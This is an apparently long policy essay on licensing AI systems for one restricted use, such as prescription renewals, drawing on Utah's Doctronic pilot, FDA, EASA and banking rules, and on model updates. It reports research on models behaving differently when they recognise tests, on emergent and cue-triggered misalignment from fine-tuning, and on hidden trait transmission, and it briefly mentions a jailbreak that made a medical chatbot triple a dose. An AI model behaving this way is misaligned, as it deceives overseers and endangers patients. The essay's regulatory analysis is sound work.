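No single method is enough, so a regulator needs to see how the evidence fits together. A safety case, which California already requires for driverless cars, sets out the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in one stated setting. Its writers divide a top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that each division also needs a reason why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

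For the clinic, the top claim might be that the assistant issues at most one dangerous renewal in 10,000 under the conditions of its licence. Part of the case could look like this.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot change a dose | Review of the software; attempts to change a dose with the assistant's login | An update to the pharmacy system might open another route |
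| It refers patients who report warning signs | Results on real and written messages | The testers may have missed a kind of symptom |
| A clinician acts on referrals in time | Response times, including on the busiest days | Clinicians may be slower once the novelty wears off |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Comparison of drugs, ages, languages and wording | Patients may write differently to a machine |

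The last column is probably the most useful to a regulator. Without it, an applicant can present a lot of favourable evidence for the first claim and say little about the second, which is much harder to support. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to challenge a case in this way before anyone relies on it.

A safety case can still be wrong, because its list of hazards may be incomplete. It also can't make up for missing evidence. Aircraft engineers can argue from the design that few faults remain, but a safety case for a language model has to rely more on test results and the safeguards around the model.

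### Who runs the tests, and whether the model can tell

A developer that tests its own system can choose the cases, judge doubtful answers leniently, decide which results to publish and keep testing new versions until one passes. A version exactly at the limit passes the 30,000-renewal test 5% of the time, so a developer that tests ten such versions, each on fresh cases, has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. An independent tester can prevent these problems by fixing the rules in advance, drawing new cases and reporting every attempt. Self-testing is still useful because the developer knows the system best and can find faults early, but a regulator should give a developer's clean run less weight than an independent tester's.

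Independence doesn't help if the test cases were in the model's training data, because the model may answer from memory. Researchers call this contamination. If half of 30,000 cases had leaked, only the other 15,000 would test how the model handles new requests, and the result would support a limit of 1 in 5,000. The clinic's private records are less likely to have leaked than a public benchmark, but this may no longer hold once someone sends them to the developer for the first test.

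A model may also recognise a test that it has never seen. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Some of this may reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers showed no sign that the model suspected a test, so searching the answers for remarks about being tested would be a poor check.

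The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, found that a reasoning model sometimes recognised a safety test without any hint and then behaved more safely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some scenarios after Anthropic suppressed its tendency to say that it was being tested. In other experiments, adding such remarks to models' reasoning or removing them hardly changed the answers. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

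The clinic could avoid much of this by running the assistant in the background on live requests while clinicians still make every decision. The requests would be real and new, with little to make the model respond as if it were being tested. Comparing its decisions with the clinicians' would also show how often the clinicians make dangerous errors. But the assistant couldn't ask patients anything, so the clinic would still need a supervised trial to find out what happens when it does.

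## Approvals limited to one use in medicine, aviation and finance

Utah began a supervised trial of a similar assistant in January 2026. The AI system, made by the company Doctronic, questions patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. In the trial's first phase, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. This is the nearest real case to the clinic's assistant, but it is unusual because Utah arranged it outside the federal system that normally approves medical software for one use at a time.

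### Intended use and off-label use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software only for the intended use that the manufacturer states, such as flagging suspected strokes on CT scans of adults' heads so that a specialist looks at those scans first. The agency judges the evidence for that use, and a major change to the intended use normally requires a new application.

Most AI software takes a route known as 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which means that both have the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can apply through a route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. For software that reads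 scans, the evidence typically includes an analysis of what could go wrong, tests of the code, and a study of accuracy on scans that experts have already labelled. (The FDA can also agree to some future updates in advance.)

Clearance by comparison with an existing device suits a stroke detector that slightly improves on earlier ones, but it suits the clinic's assistant less well because no long-established device questions patients and renews their prescriptions.

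Off-label use means using an approved product for a purpose outside its approval. American doctors may legally do this, since the FDA regulates products and leaves medical practice largely to the states, but manufacturers may not promote it. A general-purpose model can be used off-label far more widely than a stroke detector, which does only one task. Tolerating off-label use also makes sense only if a doctor is exercising judgement, which isn't the case when a clinic's patients use an AI assistant by themselves.

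It is unclear whether the FDA will treat such systems as devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports a health professional's decision if the professional can check the basis for its advice. A tool that drafts replies for a clinician might qualify, but software that issues prescription renewals directly to patients has a much weaker case. Doctronic's executives, however, regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

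Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on two open legal questions: whether the pilot's AI system needs FDA review before use, and whether it conflicts with federal misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Legally, Doctronic has a waiver, not a licence. Utah can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time, and it did so for Doctronic in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. It expressly disclaims any state endorsement of the system.

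Even so, the waiver has most of the parts of a domain-restricted licence. The system may renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The waiver does not cover anything else Doctronic offers, such as its public health chatbot.

The system may renew only medicines on a list of 192, which includes lisinopril, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and steroids but excludes controlled substances. The company also left out all injectables, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list includes the newer blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not warfarin, an older one that needs regular blood tests and dose changes. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and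 law, considers most of the medicines low-risk. On the IMDRF grid, though, one blood thinner could put the whole system in Category IV once the system issues renewals without review.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It must pass the request to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

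The clinic's assistant reads the patient's medical record, but the original agreement did not require Doctronic's system to do so. If a patient's last blood test showed failing kidneys and nobody told her, questioning her may not reveal it. In May 2026 the state considered requiring access to existing records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The changes to the pilot in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, include improved record requirements and the removal of one drug from the list.

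The agreement relaxes physician review in three phases. The table's last column uses the rule of three and treats each patient as one independent trial.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What a record with no dangerous errors would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A rate below 1 in 83 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | A rate below 1 in 417, counting both phases |
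| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals | Depends on the number sampled |

Even if the system made no errors in the first two phases, its true error rate could still be more than 20 times the clinic's limit of 1 in 10,000. The 1,250 patients also average fewer than seven for each medicine on the list. In the third phase, reviewers would see at most about one in ten of the bad renewals. The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no threshold for moving from one phase to the next.

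Doctronic has also described less checking in the second phase than the agreement requires. It told Fierce Healthcare that it would check a 10% sample, or about 100 cases instead of 1,000. A regulator should resolve a difference that large before the phase begins.

### Early results and objections

The state has published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, physicians would want more information about roughly 65 recommended renewals and consider about 87 referrals unnecessary.

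A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This figure probably overstates how often the system was right, because the second physician seems to have reviewed only the questioned renewals and might have objected to some of the others.

The reviewers also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about fainting, they could unknowingly approve a dangerous renewal. They were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The state reports in its slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but two physicians can easily agree on the wrong answer if both are missing the same fact.

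After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In Doctronic's own analyses, the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed carried a minor to moderate risk at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and the lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety in a trial this small.

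In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill is an occasion to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-rate treatment for months or years. This objection would hold even if the system always applied its rules correctly, because a renewal can satisfy every condition in the agreement and still continue a drug that a good physician would have replaced.

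The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed safety benchmarks. The physician review answers the board's concerns only for phase 1. The required visits are a better answer, though their value depends on how long the intervals are. Doctronic also argues that physicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the fair comparison may be with a physician's hurried approval. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

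Security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They used Doctronic's public chatbot, and the Utah service has some separate safeguards. The attack is therefore better evidence about the underlying system than about the service, but it shows how much the service depends on those safeguards.

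Liability is unsettled. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating the system and leaves injured patients free to sue. Utah's licensing division also promises not to discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. The licensing scheme proposed by Bressman and colleagues would make a supervising clinician liable, whereas in Utah a mistake in an unreviewed renewal might put no individual's licence at risk. TechTarget reports that Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability. Courts have not yet had to decide the matter. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the state says it has had the terms clarified.

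Mello also worries about scope creep, in which approval for one modest use quickly leads to many others. In April Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew psychiatric medicines. In October it added three pilots, including one for first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). They do not widen Doctronic's permission, but Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months after its launch, so Utah was turning to harder decisions with little evidence about unreviewed renewals.

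### Two domains in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing detailed requirements before AI takes on much authority. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) explains that Europe had no process for certifying such systems at the time. Older standards were written for software that engineers build to meet written requirements, but in machine learning the training data largely determine what the software does. EASA's guidance so far covers AI that assists people or shares tasks with them, and the agency plans to extend it to autonomous systems.

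In EASA's guidance, the operational domain describes the conditions in which the whole system should work, much as an operational design domain (ODD) does for a car. EASA uses the term ODD only for the machine-learned component inside the system. This narrower ODD has to be more detailed, giving the range and distribution of each condition that affects the component. Developers use it to decide what training data to collect and to check whether the data represent real operation. They also have to specify how the component behaves when its inputs fall outside those data.

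Suppose a camera system helps pilots land. Its operational domain might be daytime landings at 50 airports in light rain or better weather. The ODD of its image-recognition component would also cover the angle of the runway in the picture, the brightness, and the blur from drops on the lens. A landing could be inside the operational domain but outside the component's ODD if low sun shone straight into the camera.

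The same distinction would help the clinic. "Adult patients renewing one of 40 drugs" describes the whole service, but the model inside it also has to handle the languages patients write in, very long messages, and records with missing dates. An application that described only the service could easily leave these out.

EASA's approach also requires completeness, meaning that the description must include every condition that matters for safety. But ten variables with ten bands each make 10 billion combinations. Many of these never occur, while some variables, such as wind, visibility and landing speed, matter only together. Experts can often give a sensible range for each variable, but they find it much harder to describe how the variables interact.

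Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Their group at the German Aerospace Center treats each acceptable record as an anchor point. A score, α_i(*x*), measures how close a new condition *x* is to anchor *i*. It is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, along a bell curve. The method combines the scores as

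α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*))(1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two anchors give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest give almost zero, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. The developers set this threshold using separate data and a stated limit on how often they may wrongly exclude good conditions. If a record known to be unacceptable scores too high, the method shrinks the nearby bell curves until it no longer does.

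If test flights include strong wind in clear air and light wind in fog, but never strong wind in fog, a table with one range for wind and another for visibility would still permit the untested combination. The derived ODD would probably exclude it because it is far from every anchor. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems and a real aviation case, and proved that under certain assumptions the derived ODD approaches the true one as data accumulate.

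The derived boundary still depends on someone correctly labelling the records as acceptable. It also shows where data exist but not how much. A hundred nearly identical flights move the boundary no further than one does, although the method records the number of flights separately, as evidence of coverage.

In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta, also at the German Aerospace Center, try to improve coverage by using a game engine to simulate daylight, rain, snow and fog. They aim to generate scenarios throughout the ODD and along its edges, measure how much of it the scenarios cover, and use the same description of the ODD to monitor the system in flight. Full coverage would still include only the listed variables, so the simulator could reach 100% without producing glare from a wet runway if nobody had thought to list it.

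These methods are hard to apply in the clinic because a patient's message can't be fully described by a few numerical scales. Testers could rate messages on ADeLe's demand scales, but a harmless message and a dangerous one might get the same ratings. Testers could also train a neural network to recognise unfamiliar messages, but Christensen and colleagues avoid such detectors because each would need its own ODD.

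Aviation also has some uses of AI that are unusually easy to check. In one collision-avoidance system, a neural network compresses huge tables of advice that engineers have calculated. A "safety net" around the network can make sure that the compressed advice matches the tables. An AI system that responds to patients' messages can't be checked this way, because there is no table of correct answers to everything a patient might write.

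### The gap in finance

American banks rely on a different kind of control, called model risk management. Under guidance dating from 2011, a bank keeps track of the models it uses, has people who did not build them test whether they suit their purpose, and monitors the results. Supervisors examine how well the bank does this, but they don't normally license each model.

Hsu and colleagues report that in April 2026 the federal banking agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI from model risk management. The guidance can therefore cover a conventional credit-scoring formula but not an AI agent that drafts the loan decision or moves the money.

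Other laws still apply to agents despite the exclusion. A lender, for example, must still give reasons for refusing credit, whatever software it used. But Hsu and colleagues found no published standard for stating, in a form that outsiders can test, what an agent may do, how independently it may act, and what contains it. For now, each bank uses its own rules and vocabulary. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are already building agents, and at the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft credit assessments for about 1,500 staff.

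The Agent Reliability Profile, still a draft, is one proposed replacement. Hsu and colleagues worry that a serious accident will happen first and lead regulators to adopt crude rules that also block useful agents. That seems plausible, since a supervisor who can't tell a well-contained agent from a badly contained one has little choice but to restrict both.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

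The table compares the arrangements and lists Utah's separately from ordinary medical software because it works so differently. The aviation column describes the approach EASA is developing.

| | Medical software (FDA) | Utah pilot | European aviation | AI agents in US banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the use? | The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Doctronic, subject to state agreement | The developer, subject to EASA review | The bank |
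| Who tests? | The manufacturer; the FDA reviews the evidence | Doctronic's physicians, then an independent evaluator | The developer; EASA reviews the evidence | The bank, by its own methods |
| Who monitors? | The manufacturer, with reports to the FDA | Doctronic, with monthly reports to the state | The operator, with automatic checks on conditions | The bank |
| What if someone goes beyond the use? | Doctors may; manufacturers may not promote it | The waiver does not apply, and the state can end it | Crews must keep to the aircraft's approved limits | It depends on the bank's rules and general law |

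In every column, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system writes the first description of its use. The FDA, EASA and Utah can each refuse approval before the public is exposed to the system, but a bank may not need outside approval for its agent.

Aviation is probably the best guide for handling use beyond the approved domain. Medicine can tolerate off-label use because a trained person takes responsibility for it. A patient who goes from requesting a renewal to asking about chest pain isn't making a professional judgement, and may not know that she has left the domain. The licence should make the clinic responsible for keeping the assistant within its limits, as an airline is for its aircraft. Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for banks, where the claim that an agent is reliable would lapse as soon as the agent operated outside its stated limits.

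The FDA clears a product, EASA would certify a system with a learned component, and Utah waived its rules for one service while the same company's chatbot kept answering other questions elsewhere. None of these regulators has to approve a general-purpose model itself. A regulator could license the clinic's assistant in the same way, and the model's other abilities would matter only if they could affect what happens at the clinic.

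EASA's ODD for the component is the hardest part to copy. A company that trains a runway detector can choose and describe its images, but the clinic knows almost nothing about what went into its model. Even the developer may not know how well the training data covered elderly patients with kidney disease who write in Spanish. To compensate, the clinic would have to test the model on requests from its own patients, and it would need far more than 250 of them.

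## Whether a licence survives changes to the model

Suppose the clinic tests its assistant on several thousand requests from its own patients and gets a licence. Three months later, the developer replaces the model. Whether the clinic still has a licence depends on what the regulator licensed.

Licensing only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have been too narrow, because the clinic could then have given the assistant a login that lets it change doses and still kept its licence. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue for assessing the whole deployment, including its rules for when to look something up, call a larger model or hand over to a person. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by the model and its version, the software around it, the tools, the logins, the hosting, the accountable owner, and the time when these were in force.

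| What changes | Example at the clinic | Who changes it | Would the clinic know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer releases a successor | The developer | Usually |
| Hosting | The same model runs at lower numerical precision to save money | The hosting company | Probably not |
| Weights | A supplier trains the model further on the clinic's records | The supplier | Yes |
| Instructions | A new line tells the assistant to ask fewer questions | The clinic or its supplier | Yes |
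| Tools | The pharmacy system adds a button for substituting drugs | The pharmacy software company | Perhaps not |
| Patients | The clinic takes over a nursing home | The clinic | Yes, but it may not think of this as a change to the AI |

Patients are part of the ODD rather than the deployment's identity, but a change in the patient population can matter as much as a change in that identity. Use in a nursing home would bring in many more people with weak kidneys, and the old error rate would no longer apply even if the software stayed the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists new users and newly discovered hazards among the changes that can end a safety claim without any obvious failure.

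### Unannounced changes

Most organisations reach a large model through an endpoint, an internet address that a hosting company runs. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) note that an endpoint can appear to work normally while the company changes the weights, the numerical precision, the software that runs the model or the hardware. The company can also revise hidden instructions or reroute requests without changing the model's public name, according to *Silent Updates* (2026). Published evaluations may then describe a system that the company no longer serves.

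Such changes have caused real faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents with the chatbot Grok in 2025, after rogue employees or bad updates altered its hidden instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often endpoints change. The researchers sent a tiny request to each of 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, and compared each day's results with the next day's. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. One host, Nebius AI, replied that it makes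 changes regularly but could not give details.

The check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a regulator could easily require it and also require hosts to announce changes. It can't show whether a change matters to patients, because very small numerical differences also trigger it.

### How far an update reaches

Chishti and colleagues also tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on 25 programming prompts. They ran each prompt three to five times and did much of the work by hand. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but output for tasks that required a strict data format changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra information. A person might not mind, but a program that expected the old format would fail. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a safety test on the next, which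 the team interprets as a sign of an unannounced change to the model. With so few runs, the difference could easily have been chance. The study identifies useful examples of failure but is much too small to show how common they are.

Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A clinic's supplier might do this to teach the model local procedures. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

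Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example for teaching. The team therefore suspects that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples. Other researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

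The effect of fine-tuning varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful or flawed datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. The Qwen result may only mean that the training method reached fewer parts of that model. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, which is reassuring for a clinic with good records.

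Their results are less reassuring about testing. Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a few questions and report one score. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A regulator who retested a model with only those eight questions could miss a large change in how often it deceives people.

Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as response length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning, and suppressing it during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that common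 remedies can hide the problem, so that a model passes standard tests and misbehaves only when a particular cue appears. Inspecting the training data isn't a complete safeguard either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even after researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

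Ordinary medical fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam hardly moved, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A clinic that checked only medical knowledge after such an update would probably miss the drop in refusals. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), two medical models scored lower on safety than the Qwen models they were built from, and the larger one lost more. The effect varies between models, and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models had become consistently safer while three others had become less safe.

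### What existing rules do

A regulator could license a single version of the model, so that any change ends the licence. This works if the clinic controls the software. But companies that host models retire old versions, partly because each one takes up computing capacity, and the clinic can't stop them. The clinic could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers for as long as it liked, but it would miss improvements and might keep a known flaw. Medical guidelines would also change while the model stayed the same.

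The EU's AI Act is more flexible. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The examples in *Update Opacity* (2026) include a move from supporting decisions to making them and an unplanned update that changes a system's accuracy. For systems that keep learning, the Act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. A plan to adopt a supplier's next model probably would not qualify as a planned change when nobody at the clinic or its supplier knows what that model will do differently.

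In the United States, the FDA can approve some future updates together with a device, under a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol states how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, with the acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
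3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a change that follows the plan needs no new marketing submission. If a change fails the criteria, the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends recording it but not implementing it. The maker of a stroke detector could use such a plan to retrain on images from a new scanner, and the clinic's supplier could use one to add ten named drugs. The plan suits these cases because the manufacturer chooses the change, whereas a new general-purpose model from another company may alter everything at once.

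Manufacturers already update cars over the air after regulators have approved the cars. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in Europe and Japan but not in the United States, requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved, and to have the approval extended if it does. Such a check might have caught the update that apparently caused Waymo's school-bus failures, but a rule that delayed every update for months would also delay repairs.

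The Agent Reliability Profile is stricter about time. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a profile is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. It becomes invalid if the agent enters a new domain, takes more consequential actions, loses a critical control or gains new routes for delegating work, or if any change to the model or its surrounding software could alter the tested behaviour. If the vendor ships a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. Hsu and colleagues do not settle which changes need a full evaluation and which need only a limited one.

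*R-BED* (2026) partly answers this with a register that lists what each piece of evidence depends on and how critically. A change affects only the evidence that depends on the changed part. If the clinic's model changes, the results on fainting patients become invalid, but the proof that the assistant's login cannot change a dose still holds because it does not depend on the model. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs retesting after anything bigger than a patch. The scheme does not account for the combined effect of many small patches, so a regulator would have to cap their number or total size.

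### Declaring a change in advance

Both the EU and FDA rules assume that a developer can show that an update changed only what it was supposed to change. In November 2026, Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, proposed a way to do this for language models, based on a change envelope, the range of inputs on which the developer declares in advance that decisions may change. It works as follows:

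1. Before training the update, the developer defines the envelope with a fixed rule, a written description that a fixed AI judge applies, or a score with a threshold.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text.
3. After training, the old and new versions both process the same real requests.
4. An auditor counts how often their decisions differ on requests outside the envelope. This share is the leakage.
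5. The auditor issues a certificate once an upper bound on the leakage falls below the agreed limit.

Suppose the clinic's supplier wants the assistant to follow a new guideline for patients with diabetes, who send 10% of requests. Of 1,000 requests, 900 come from other patients and are outside the envelope. If the old and new versions answer 27 of those 900 differently, the leakage is 3%. The audit doesn't need a pharmacist, because nobody has to work out which version was right.

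The developer has to commit to the envelope before training. Otherwise, it could draw the envelope around whatever had changed and report no leakage. An envelope that covered every request would also have no leakage, so the certificate must state how much of the traffic falls inside it.

Auditors who watch results come in will be tempted to stop at a lucky moment. In a simulation, recomputing an ordinary 95% bound every five requests wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit of 2%. Usama and Qadir use a confidence sequence instead, which stays valid however often the auditor looks. After *t* requests outside the envelope, of which *S* changed, it gives every possible leakage rate *p* the score

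M_t(*p*) = B(1 + *S*, 1 + *t* − *S*) / [*p*^*S* (1 − *p*)^(*t* − *S*)]

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. A high score means that *p* fits the results badly. The score of the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor's upper bound is the largest *p* that still scores below 20. If no decision changes, the formula reduces to 1 / [(*t* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*t*], and 451 requests are enough to certify leakage below 2%. A test of fixed length would need 149, and a variant that fixes the limit in advance needs 172.

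Certificates for successive updates can also be combined. If a decision outside every envelope differs from the original model's, at least one update must have changed it. The total drift is therefore at most the sum of the leakages. The auditor divides the 5% risk of error among the updates, giving later ones less, so that the risk for the whole series stays within 5%. With a leakage limit of 5% per update, quarterly updates allow up to 20% drift in a year, and after 20 updates the bound reaches 100% and is meaningless. If the clinic uses each certificate to decide which version goes live, the next audit generally needs fresh requests.

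The researchers measured leakage mainly on multiple-choice questions from 11 domains. Their updates included training on medical questions, on legal questions, and on a rule for filing science and technology news under Business. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with "anchoring", which penalises the new version during training when its answers to a separate set of questions in the same format differ from the old version's.

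| Update | Qwen 7B, ordinary | Qwen 7B, anchored | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News filing | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the decisions that changed were outside the envelope. In the news update, Business was always option C, so the model partly learned to choose C, even on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

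None of the ordinary updates in the table could get a certificate at 5%. All six anchored updates could, after 200 to 1,750 requests, some with a stronger penalty than in the table. A clinic with 200 requests a day outside the envelope would reach those totals in one to nine days. After four updates in a row, including one that edited facts, total drift was 4.3% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama with anchoring, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% without it. However, anchoring removed part of Qwen's small improvement on medical questions.

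Processing the same questions in different batches changed almost 1% of decisions even when the models were unchanged, so the method cannot yet certify that an update changes much less than 1% of decisions. The clinic's limit of one dangerous renewal in 10,000 is 100 times lower than 1%. In open-ended chat, different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update could be certified even to a limit of 10%. A certificate could therefore cover the assistant's decision to renew or refer, but not the questions it asks patients.

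An average can also hide a severe failure in one group. One anchored update that edited facts had an overall leakage of only 5.3%, but it changed about 90% of the answers about closely related subjects. The clinic should therefore certify blood thinners separately.

The biggest obstacle is probably the envelope. A supplier that adds a guideline can name the patients it affects, but a company that releases a new general-purpose model intends it to be better at nearly everything, so an accurate envelope would cover nearly everything.

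### Changed decisions and worse decisions

Leakage counts improvements as well as mistakes. In the experiments, Qwen's medical update changed 7.7% of decisions outside the envelope from right to wrong or from wrong to right, yet accuracy there rose by 1.1 percentage points. A regulator would have approved the update on accuracy alone but refused it on leakage alone.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests whether an update is worse by checking only the cases where the old and new versions disagree. Where they make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases can't affect the comparison. Suppose the clinic runs both versions on 10,000 old requests and they disagree on 300. A pharmacist reviews those 300 and finds that the new version was right in 180 and the old one in 120. The new version therefore makes 60 fewer errors, an improvement of 0.6 percentage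 points. But it also makes 120 new mistakes, and if two of them are dangerous renewals, the assistant may have exceeded its limit even though it is more accurate overall.

In Balachandran's trials, this approach needed a median of 327 human judgements, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample. More than half of the harmless updates needed no human judgements, because the versions disagreed too rarely for the difference to matter. The trials used classifiers and language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The guarantees do not cover open-ended text.

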